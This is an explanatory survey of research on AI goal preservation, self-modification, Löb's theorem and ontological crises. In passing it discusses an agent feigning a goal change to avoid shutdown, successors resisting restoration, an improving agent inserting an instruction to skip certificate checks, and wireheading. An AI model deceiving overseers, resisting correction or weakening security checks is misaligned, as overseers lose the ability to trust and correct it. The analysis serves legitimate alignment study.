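The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might use the bug by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its utility function alone, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for this type. They warn that designers who forget about self-modification are likely to build one of the other two. More intelligence would not stop the hedonistic agent from modifying itself, and could make the problem worse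 by helping it find more ways to do so.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function. His agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases expected value, so it keeps its existing design when a change would make no difference. Everitt and colleagues point out that this shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, and other optimal policies might not. They prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is "essentially" non-modifying. The agent might still rewrite its code to run faster, for example, as long as it still behaves as well by its current utility function.

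Omohundro had noticed the hedonistic problem too. If a chess robot's goal is to maximize an internal count of its wins, it can increase the count without playing. People call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres kept pressing a button and refused food. Miller and colleagues do not regard it as a change of goal. In their view, the robot's goal was always a high count, and its designers were wrong to think the goal was to win at chess.

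The proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't settle whether an agent would keep its goal through a jump in intelligence. Their agent plans optimally from the start, so no upgrade could improve its planning, and it never faces the paperclip agent's gamble. They also assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. This excludes cases where other agents learn its goals and treat it differently because of them.

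### Changing a goal on purpose

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its own final goals. The first is social signalling. If others can see an agent's goals, it may get better deals by changing them, for example by coming to value keeping its commitments for their own sake. Second, other agents may have preferences about its goals, which it may have reason to satisfy or frustrate. Third, an agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Finally, part of a utility function may not be worth the memory it takes up, so an agent could delete elaborate preferences about an event that will almost certainly never happen.

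In all four cases the agent still judges the change by its present goals, so the first premise of Omohundro's argument holds. But the fourth premise fails, because the agent expects that changing its goals will better fulfill its present ones.

Human behaviour is harder to reconcile with this argument. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have a child, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Perhaps this person already values becoming someone who cares like that, or perhaps they want the experience of being a parent and accept the change in their goals that comes with it. Either explanation would make the example consistent with the argument, but both are easy to supply after the fact.

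Miller and colleagues take the social cases much further. Suppose a paperclip agent could make 1,000 paperclips with help from a woman, Alice, and only 500 without her. It promises her a reward that would use up resources for 100 paperclips. But once Alice has helped, giving her the reward would only reduce the number of paperclips, so the agent won't do it. Alice foresees this and doesn't help. If the agent changes its utility function so that breaking a promise is worse than losing 100 paperclips, and lets Alice see the change, she will help. The agent ends up with 900 paperclips instead of 500, so the change was good even by its old goal.

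They also imagine a paperclip agent that reaches roughly human intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. A promise to look after their welfare would not be credible, since the agent could break it once it no longer feared them. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. It also makes its code easier to read so people can check that the change is real. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes superintelligent and able to do so.

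A series of such changes could take an agent a long way from its original goal. In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their mixed goal the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximiser saw each change as an improvement when it made it, but it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by ruling out, when it made the first change, any later change that was worse by its original goal.

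Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis because the changes depend on the agent's intelligence. They define the "strong" thesis as the claim that intelligence and goals can combine freely in every environment, and the "weak" thesis as the claim that each combination is possible in at least some environment. They claim to refute only the strong thesis. (Arbital uses "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction.) But most of their cases involve an agent changing its goal, which counts against goal persistence, not orthogonality.

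They think an agent is likely to change its goal for these reasons only if it cares how others will treat it and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent that suddenly became the most powerful in its environment would have little need for others' trust and would probably keep its goal. One that gained power slowly among rivals of similar strength might give up almost all of its original goal to compete. So a slow takeoff, which gives people more chances to correct a system, might also give the system more reasons to change its own goals.

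This depends on when the agent makes the change. The agent in the story rewrote its goals while people could still turn it off, and the new goals lasted through its rise to superintelligence. But it would have served its original goal even better by fooling people into believing it had changed. If developers cannot read a system's goals reliably, they will trust a sincere change no more than a convincing fake.

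### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the assumption made so far that an agent would be making a mistake if it dropped its goal for no benefit. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom and Omohundro rely only on means-rationality because they want their conclusions to apply to any intelligent agent, whatever its goals. Southan and colleagues argue that means-rationality never requires an agent to keep a goal.

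In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the job. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires. She stops on the second day, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is not means-irrational at any time.

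The obvious reply is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows there won't be one unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this, and agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need later. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will then never fail to achieve a goal it still has when it fails.

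Critics answer that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it ever fails at a goal it still has. This seems right. Someone who takes every sensible step towards a goal and fails through bad luck has not been irrational, while someone who does nothing about it and succeeds by accident has. Marian neglects a necessary means on the first day, so she is irrational that day, whatever happens to her goal overnight.

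Southan and colleagues can get some support from the wide-scope view of instrumental rationality, which Way defends in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*. It requires you either to intend the necessary means to your end or not to intend the end. A person who wants to run a marathon but won't train can therefore become rational again by giving up on the marathon. On this view, Marian would not be irrational if she dropped her goal at the moment she decided against the button. But if she goes on wanting a blue wall for the rest of the day, she violates even this requirement, because she has the end without intending the means.

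The dispute is partly about what a goal is. One critic objects that it is odd to call something an agent's goal if the agent doesn't care whether it ever happens. Southan replies that a terminal goal only has to be something the agent pursues for its own sake, and that a superintelligence may not care about its goals the way people do.

Omohundro's agents escape the problem because of how he defines them. An agent that maximises expected utility by its present utility function gives a high value to pressing the button and a low value to leaving it, so it presses. To make the difference explicit, let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, let $U_0$ be the utility function the agent has now, and let $U_t$ be the one it will have at time $t$. An agent could maximise either of these:

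$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t U_0(s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t U_t(s_t)\Big]$$

An agent that maximises the first sum has a reason to keep its goal, whereas one that maximises the second would be eager to swap its goal for an easier one, much like the hedonistic chess player. Southan and colleagues claim only that an AI would not be instrumentally irrational merely because it abandoned its goal. They don't predict which sum an AI would maximise or that AIs will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

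Even if the paper is wrong about Marian, it exposes a weak point in the usual argument. An AI can be very good at prediction and planning without evaluating the whole future by its current goals, so intelligence alone does not guarantee that it will protect them. Whether it does depends on what developers build or what training produces. Some language models have behaved in tests as if to protect their goals, but it is not obvious that they did so for Omohundro's reason.

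### Desires picked at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent gets its intrinsic desires at random and asks which choices instrumental rationality then makes more likely. He finds a bias towards choices that preserve the agent's desires, as Bostrom predicted.

A simple calculation, much cruder than Gallow's own analysis, shows why an agent might choose to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between two options, and the value it now places on each is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If it keeps its desires, it will pick the option it now prefers, which is worth 2/3 on average. If it first gets a new set of random desires, its choice will be unrelated to its present preferences, and the average falls to 1/2. With ten options, keeping its desires would be worth about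 0.91 on average, and changing them would still be worth only 1/2. An agent that expects an upgrade to give it many more options therefore has more to lose if the upgrade also changes its desires.

Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards choices that give the agent more options later. These biases could conflict when an agent considers a risky upgrade, since the upgrade may greatly increase its options but leave its future desires to chance. We also can't predict what a particular agent will do from a bias alone. For example, the paperclip agent's desires are fixed, and it should take the gamble whenever the odds are better than about 9%. Developers don't pick an AI's desires at random, so the tendency to preserve them could be much stronger or weaker in the systems they train.

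## Can an agent make sure that a far more capable successor shares its goals?

An agent that wants to keep its goal through an upgrade needs good grounds for believing, before it switches the successor on, that a much better planner will pursue the same goal. Nobody has shown how a realistic agent could justify that belief. The mathematical results so far concern very simple agents, and in several of these results the number of upgrades matters more than their size.

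### Trusting a mind one cannot simulate

An agent can't use the most direct check, which would be to work out everything the successor would do and see whether it served the goal. Fallenstein and Soares explain in *Vingean Reflection* that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and they call an agent's reasoning about its more intelligent future versions Vingean reflection.

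The principle still allows an agent to know something about a more capable successor. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves. If they could, they could have beaten the world champion themselves. But they expected it to try to win because they knew how it chose its moves. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* applies the same idea to a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know what it will think of, but it would not think longer if it expected that to make it try to lose. An agent judging its successor has to reason abstractly too, inferring what the successor's decisions will tend to achieve from how it makes them.

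The usual model of a rational agent doesn't describe this kind of reasoning. To calculate the expected utility of building a successor, an ideal agent considers every outcome that might follow, and those outcomes depend on what the successor does. The model therefore assumes the agent can already follow the successor's reasoning to its end.

Testing has its own limits. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an evolutionary search program that was meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program's solution used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. A superintelligent successor would have many more such options, so Soares and Fallenstein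 want both tests and a formal understanding of why a system should behave well.

Much of the early research therefore studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. Fallenstein and Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not expect real agents to rely on proofs alone. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

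### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the main difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property of an agent "tiles" if it repeats from one version to the next, like tiles across a floor.

Let $T$ be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in $T$ that the action will achieve its goal. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same goal but finds proofs much faster. To approve the successor, it would like to argue as follows:

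1. The successor will take an action only if it has found a proof in $T$ that the action achieves the goal.
2. So for any action the successor takes, $T$ proves that the action achieves the goal.
3. So the action does achieve the goal.

The agent can establish the first two steps by inspecting the successor's design. The third step goes from "there is a proof of this in $T$" to "this is true". If the agent had the proof, it could check each line and accept the conclusion. But only the successor will be clever enough to find these proofs, so the agent needs a general guarantee that whatever $T$ proves is true. It has to prove that guarantee in $T$, because it acts only on proofs in $T$.

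Write $\Box\varphi$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$", where $\varphi$ is any statement, and $\vdash$ for "proves". The agent needs $T$ to prove $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$ about what an action will achieve. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out in any useful form:

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi$$

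So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$ anyway. If $T$ proved that every statement provable in $T$ is true, it would prove, for example, that if $0=1$ is provable, then $0=1$. Since $T$ also proves that $0$ is not $1$, it would prove that $0=1$ is unprovable, and therefore that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system like $T$ can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything.

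The general proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, and let $L$ be the sentence "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$". Gödel showed how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Now reason inside $T$:

1. Suppose that $T$ proves $L$. A computer can check that proof, so $T$ also proves that $T$ proves $L$.
2. Putting that fact together with $L$ gives a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$.
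3. By the original supposition, $\varphi$ is therefore true.

These steps show that if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$. This statement is $L$ itself, so $T$ has proved $L$, and by the first two steps it also proves $\varphi$. The argument works for any $\varphi$, however absurd, so an agent whose system guaranteed all of its own proofs could "prove" that any action achieved its goal.

The obstacle exists even if the successor is no more intelligent than the agent. The agent could not approve an exact copy of itself, or rely on its own future decisions when it plans.

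A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound, meaning that everything the weaker one proves is true. Let $T_0$ be the original system, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom that $T_n$ is sound. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$, and so on. After a hundred generations, the successor uses $T_0$ and can't approve a successor of its own, and starting with a stronger system in the sequence would only delay this.

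This scheme limits the number of upgrades. A successor uses up one level of trust whether it finds proofs a million times faster or only slightly faster. An agent with few levels left would therefore do better to take one big jump than a hundred small steps, if it could verify each successor's design equally well.

### Ways round it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered ways to stop the levels from running out. One is to use an unspecified number, $\kappa$, in the axioms to represent how many levels remain. If $\kappa$ is above zero and the system proves a statement about $\kappa$, the agent may accept the same statement about $\kappa-1$. Nobody has to choose a value for $\kappa$, so every generation can use the same axioms.

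An agent that trusts its successors too freely has a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to press a button eventually. It knows that its successor will act only in ways that guarantee a press, so it can leave the job to the successor. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor. Every generation has a seemingly valid reason to wait, so nobody ever presses the button.

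Another approach drops the requirement of certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities, but he did not prove that an agent reasoning this way would keep its properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some proofs of this kind. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that version. The paper's agents use updateless decision theory, so they do what they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would face.

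Their simplest theorem is about an agent that starts by choosing a plan that covers every situation. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the environment responds only to behaviour, the self-modifying plan can't be better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once, so it never has to trust a later self to decide anything.

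A more realistic version of the agent makes each decision as it comes up. It knows that its later self will choose the option with the highest expected utility, but not which option that will be. Demski and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it knew what the choice would be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note, relaxes the assumption about the estimate by allowing a small error. The result then has an error of the same size, which is a permanent obstacle unless the agent can reduce it towards zero by learning.

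These theorems avoid Löb's obstacle, but they don't apply to a sudden jump in intelligence. They show that an agent has no positive reason to change its decision rule, but they don't rule out that an upgrade made for another purpose, such as faster planning, would alter its utility function. Demski and colleagues also doubt that an agent could learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences. They expect the results to be "still woefully unrealistic" even with their planned improvements.

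Programmers might avoid the problem by keeping the proof checker outside the system. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring a self-modifying program to supply a proof with each modification. If people already trust the checker and the program cannot alter it, the program doesn't need to prove that its own reasoning is sound. The checker could then accept a proof that no human could have found. But somebody would have to express "shares the old system's goal" as a precise property of the new code, which might be feasible for a program with an explicit utility function.

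### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues showed that their "realistic" agent can safely modify itself, assuming that it always takes the best available action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect.

They kept the same model, with utility at each step between 0 and 1. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that each further step counts for 1% less, the most that an agent can expect from any point onwards is $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. Putting an error of 0.01 into their formulas gives the following worst cases:

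| Imperfection | Meaning of an error of 0.01 | Largest loss, out of 100 | Grows over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | The agent's choices fall up to 0.01 short of the best expected total | 0.01 at first, 1.5 after 500 steps, everything after about 920 | Yes, exponentially |
| Wrong utility function | The utility of each step is off by up to 0.01 | 2 | No |
| Wrong beliefs | The probabilities are off by up to 0.01 | Between about 50 and 99.5 | No |

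They also considered an agent that discounts the future too heavily. Its worst-case loss depends on how far its discount factor is from the correct one and does not grow over time either.

Imperfect choice is so harmful because the agent barely notices damage in the distant future. At the first step, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. If the agent's choices can fall short by at most $\epsilon$ in total, then

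$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta\le\epsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\le\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}$$

A modification that ruined everything from step 1,000 onwards would reduce the value the agent now assigns to its future by only about 0.004, which is within its tolerance of 0.01. An agent that couldn't modify itself would still be nearly optimal when it reached step 1,000, but one that can may by then have replaced itself with a successor that has no such standard. Cutting the error to a tenth would delay the point at which the agent could lose everything by only about 230 steps.

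A perfect optimiser with mistaken knowledge doesn't deteriorate like this, because it never makes a modification that looks worse by its own beliefs and goals. But even with beliefs only slightly wrong, the agent in the table could lose at least half of all attainable value from the start. For a one-time upgrade, that is worse than the slow decline from imperfect choice, which does almost no damage in the first few steps.

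Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and they assume that no human operator can correct the agent. They measure misalignment by how much value the agent loses according to the original utility function, so a successor with the right goal but poor judgement can score as badly as one with a different goal. Their theorem therefore shows that self-modification can be dangerous for an imperfect agent, but not that its goal will change.

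### One jump or a hundred steps

Suppose an agent can reach the same level of intelligence in one jump or in a hundred small steps. If each step keeps the goal with probability $q$, independently of the others, the goal survives $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. At $q = 0.99$, the goal has only a 0.37 chance of surviving all hundred steps. If the single jump would keep the goal with probability 0.9, the small steps are safer only if each has less than about a one in 950 chance of losing it.

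This assumes that nobody corrects any mistakes. Now suppose that someone checks the goal after every upgrade, and when the check finds that the goal has changed, they restore the previous version and try again. The chance that the final system has the original goal is then:

| Route | No check | Check catches 90% of failures | Check catches 99% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
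| A hundred steps at 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| A hundred steps at 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Checking helps the jump as much as the small steps only if it works equally well after both, which there is little reason to expect. After a small step, the old system is nearly as capable as the new one and may understand most of what it does. After a huge jump, the old system is checking a far more capable one that may be able to deceive it. If the check catches 90% of failures after small steps and none after the jump, a hundred steps that each have a 0.99 chance of preserving the goals are about as safe as the jump. If it catches 99% after small steps, the steps are much safer.

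Restoring the old version also requires that the new one not prevent it. A successor with a different goal has the same instrumental reason to protect its goal as its predecessor did. If the successor is only slightly more capable than the people or systems overseeing it, they may still be able to replace it, even if they discover the changed goal several upgrades later. After a large enough jump in capability, they may be unable to replace it at all.

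The calculation also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If one hidden flaw caused every failure, a system that got through the first step would probably get through the rest, and a hundred steps would be less dangerous than calculated. But a check that missed the flaw once would probably keep missing it. A goal can also change a little at each step without being lost outright. A hundred small, equal changes in the same direction add up to a hundred times one change, while changes in random directions typically add up to about ten times.

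So a jump is worse if it is less reliable than the whole series of steps it replaces, or if it leaves people and the earlier system unable to find and repair mistakes. Its size or speed alone does not make it worse. Both conditions seem likely for a very large jump, but nobody has measured either probability, and the figures above only illustrate the comparison.

### When the successor is a newly trained network

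An agent that rewrites its own code might be able to copy its utility function unchanged into the new version, but a neural network has no obvious part to copy. If an AI builds its successor by training a new network, it chooses the data, the feedback and the training method, and any goals the new network has result from that process. The proof-based argument then fails at its first step, because the agent can't tell from the network's design that the network will act only in ways that serve the goal. The agent would have to estimate the upgrade's reliability by experiment.

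In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey systems that change themselves across successive versions. They note that experience alone doesn't determine what a system learns, because many policies fit the same data. The system's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some policies over others, determines which one it learns. In their definition, recursive self-improvement changes both this bias and the mechanism that updates it. Two generations could therefore learn different goals from the same data. Pu and colleagues warn that changing the update mechanism may also invalidate earlier checks. An agent could then infer little from a hundred successful upgrades about its chances with the next one.

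Training a new network also has an advantage over repeated copying. If developers train every generation from the same trustworthy source, such as human feedback, each network gets its goal from that source instead of its predecessor, so one generation's mistakes need not pass to the next. This advantage shrinks as AI systems take over writing the training data and grading the results.

Successors can inherit mistakes. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system called Hyperagents, in which one AI agent improves both another agent and its own method of improvement. The experimenters planted benchmark tasks that involved self-signed security certificates, which no third party has vouched for. The improving agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless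 tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. The flaw was an instruction rather than a terminal goal, and anyone reading the instructions could have found it. A comparable flaw in a network's parameters would be much harder to see.

Evidence that developers can repair such flaws across generations is still limited. Pu and colleagues say that studies of reusable improvement methods have focused more on whether capability rises than on whether safety constraints hold and people can still intervene as it does. Self-improving language models can also drift in ways that a capability score would not reveal.

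Such a score is an unreliable guide even to the capability of later generations. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code, and found a mismatch between a version's score on a programming benchmark and its potential for further self-improvement. A developer who always builds on the highest-scoring version may therefore pass over one with more potential to improve. A test of a version's goals may not predict its descendants' goals any better.

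Comparisons become harder still if the test changes along with the system. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) introduces the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluation gets harder as the agent improves. Its developers acknowledge that this should worry people, since a fixed test works because the target stays still. A moving target may be worth the trouble when testing capabilities, because a system soon outgrows an easy test. But to test goals, developers would need to keep at least one standard that the system cannot revise. Otherwise, the tests could drift along with a successor's goals, and it could pass every one even though its goals had changed.

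## What happens to a goal when the agent's model of the world changes?

The goal may stop applying to anything the agent believes exists. An agent states its goal in the concepts it has at the time, and a much better model of the world may not contain those concepts. A successor could then inherit an exact copy of the old utility function and find nothing in its own model for the function to score.

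An agent's ontology is the set of basic concepts with which it models the world, and an ontology shift is a change in that set. De Blanc (2011) named the resulting problem an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He describes an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It still has the same utility function but can no longer tell which outcomes are better.

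### Diamonds without basic atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates the difficulty using an agent that has unlimited computing power and wants as much diamond as possible. The goal looks precise, since diamond can be measured by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, so the agent's model treats every atom as a basic object with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of its neighbours. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

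The agent then sees experimental evidence of nuclei. If its design lets it consider only universes made of basic atoms, it can't conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with electrons around it. It has to find the simplest atomic universe that would explain the evidence. Arbital suggests this would be a universe containing an enormous computer, itself made of basic atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the computer.

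Letting the agent believe in nuclei doesn't help if its utility function stays the same. It would find no type-6 objects in the new model, so every outcome there would get the same score, $c$. Let $\epsilon$ be the small probability it still gives to the old model. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then:

$$EU(a)=(1-\epsilon)\,c+\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,\ \text{old model}]$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the agent's choices depend entirely on the second, whether $\epsilon$ is one in ten or one in a billion. The agent would choose its actions only for their effects in a world it has nearly ruled out.

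Intuitively, the agent should decide that "carbon atom" had always meant an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no known formula that would produce it in general.

A jump in intelligence could cause this problem even if the agent discovered no new physics. A realistic agent would describe the world at several levels, using wings to think about aerodynamics and atoms to think about chemistry. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about what they are made of. If its utility function referred to the old representation, that change could be enough to disconnect the function from diamonds.

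Programmers could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes. But that would encourage wireheading, since the agent could show its camera pictures of diamonds. De Blanc also rejects this approach, because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world.

One commenter on the Arbital entry thinks the diamond example creates the difficulty it is meant to illustrate, because nobody would write a useful goal by hand in terms of one particular model. An AI that had learned from experience what a diamond is could repeat that learning process after its model of physics changed, and would probably update its idea of a diamond along with its other beliefs. This is a good objection to hand-written utility functions, and it fits modern systems better than type numbers do.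 But an agent can have an accurate new concept of diamond without its motivation shifting to that concept. The commenter agrees that getting an agent to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, but finds the diamond example a strange way to describe it.

### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc's own proposal covers small models with a finite number of states. His agent starts with an old model, $O_0$, whose states have utilities, and comes to prefer a new model, $O_1$, whose states have none. He constructs a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones. It need not match each new state to a single old state, and can instead give a probability for each. A new state $s'$ then gets the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

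$$U_1(s')=\sum_{s\in O_0}\phi(s\mid s')\,U_0(s)$$

The map between the two models should depend only on their structure, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, the map should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should match them almost exactly.

To find such a map, de Blanc also constructs a second one, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new, which need not be a true inverse. He then checks how well each model can simulate the other. The agent translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability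 distribution approximates another, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and it wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that there are five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best map it found was roughly this:

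| New square | Old square it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

The result is clean partly because the agent can see the right end. If it had instead wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would make the second new square worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5, although the agent had never given any square a value between 0 and 1. The translation is also imperfect, since an agent that starts on the old second square has only about an 85% chance of returning to it after translating into the new model and back.

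De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. The search found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change would improve, so a single run might not find the best one. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, which is unlikely if an upgrade gives it better instruments, and it would take too much computation for large models. More fundamentally, someone has to choose how to measure the mismatch between the models, and critics of this approach regard that choice as closer to a preference than to a question rationality could settle.

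### Two goals from one

Arbital discusses whether a diamond maximiser that had just discovered neutrons should count carbon-14 as carbon. A simplified version of this case shows how much can depend on the way the agent translates its old model into the new one. Suppose an agent's old model has two kinds of atom. Carbon forms four bonds and weighs 12 units, while nitrogen forms three bonds and weighs 14. The agent values each carbon atom at 1 and each nitrogen atom at 0. In its new model, the number of protons determines how an atom bonds, and the protons and neutrons together determine its weight, so an atom can form four bonds like carbon but weigh 14 units like nitrogen.

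The agent now needs a value for each of four kinds of atom, including nitrogen-12, even though it lasts only a fraction of a second. One reasonable map gives bonding and weight equal importance. Another gives bonding 90% of the importance, and a third gives weight 90%.

| New kind of atom | Bonds like | Weighs like | Value, equal importance | Value, mostly bonding | Value, mostly weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
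| Carbon-12 | Carbon | Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carbon-14 | Carbon | Nitrogen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Nitrogen-12 | Nitrogen | Carbon | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nitrogen-14 | Nitrogen | Nitrogen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three maps treat carbon-12 and nitrogen-14 the same way, as these are the only atoms that fit the old descriptions. The other two atoms rank differently from map to map, which can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can make either 100 atoms of carbon-12 or 150 of carbon-14. Under the equal map, the carbon-14 counts as only 75, so the agent makes carbon-12. Under the map weighted towards bonding, it counts as 135, so the agent makes carbon-14.

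De Blanc's criterion would select whichever map made the models better at simulating each other. The criterion compares the models by what the agent can do and see, so the choice of map would partly depend on whether the agent's laboratory was better equipped for chemistry or for weighing. That seems a poor reason to value one atom more than another.

By averaging to get 0.5, the agent also treats an undecided question about what to value as if it were uncertainty about a fact. An expected utility of 0.5 might normally mean that a stone has an even chance of being diamond, which the agent could test. But this agent already knows everything relevant about carbon-14. No experiment could reveal whether it is "really" the carbon of the old model, because the old model never distinguished bonding from weight.

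Arbital therefore recommends that an AI ask its programmers about ambiguous cases instead of averaging over the possible matches. This would work well for carbon-14 but could fail after a larger shift, because the AI's concept of a programmer might need translating too. If the AI had learned that programmers are made of carbon atoms and now found only quantum fields, it might not know whom to ask.

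### Tegmark and Yudkowsky on goal retention

The diamond agent's new model contains something that resembles its old goal, but the physicist Max Tegmark, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), thinks that some goals would have no such counterpart. He finds Omohundro's argument for goal preservation plausible, but sees a tension between keeping a goal and building a better model of the world. He imagines an AI that aims to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance until it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark suspects that "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" could turn out to be undefined in the same way.

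Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the utility function in this example is stable. It would still correctly detect any soul, but it finds none in the universes the AI now thinks likely. The AI's behavior would depend on the rest of its design, but one obvious possibility is that it would base most of its decisions on the remote chance that hidden souls exist. The diamond agent has the same problem. The AI has kept its goal in the strict sense of goal persistence, so Tegmark's example shows that an unchanged goal can become useless to the people who chose it, not that learning changes goals.

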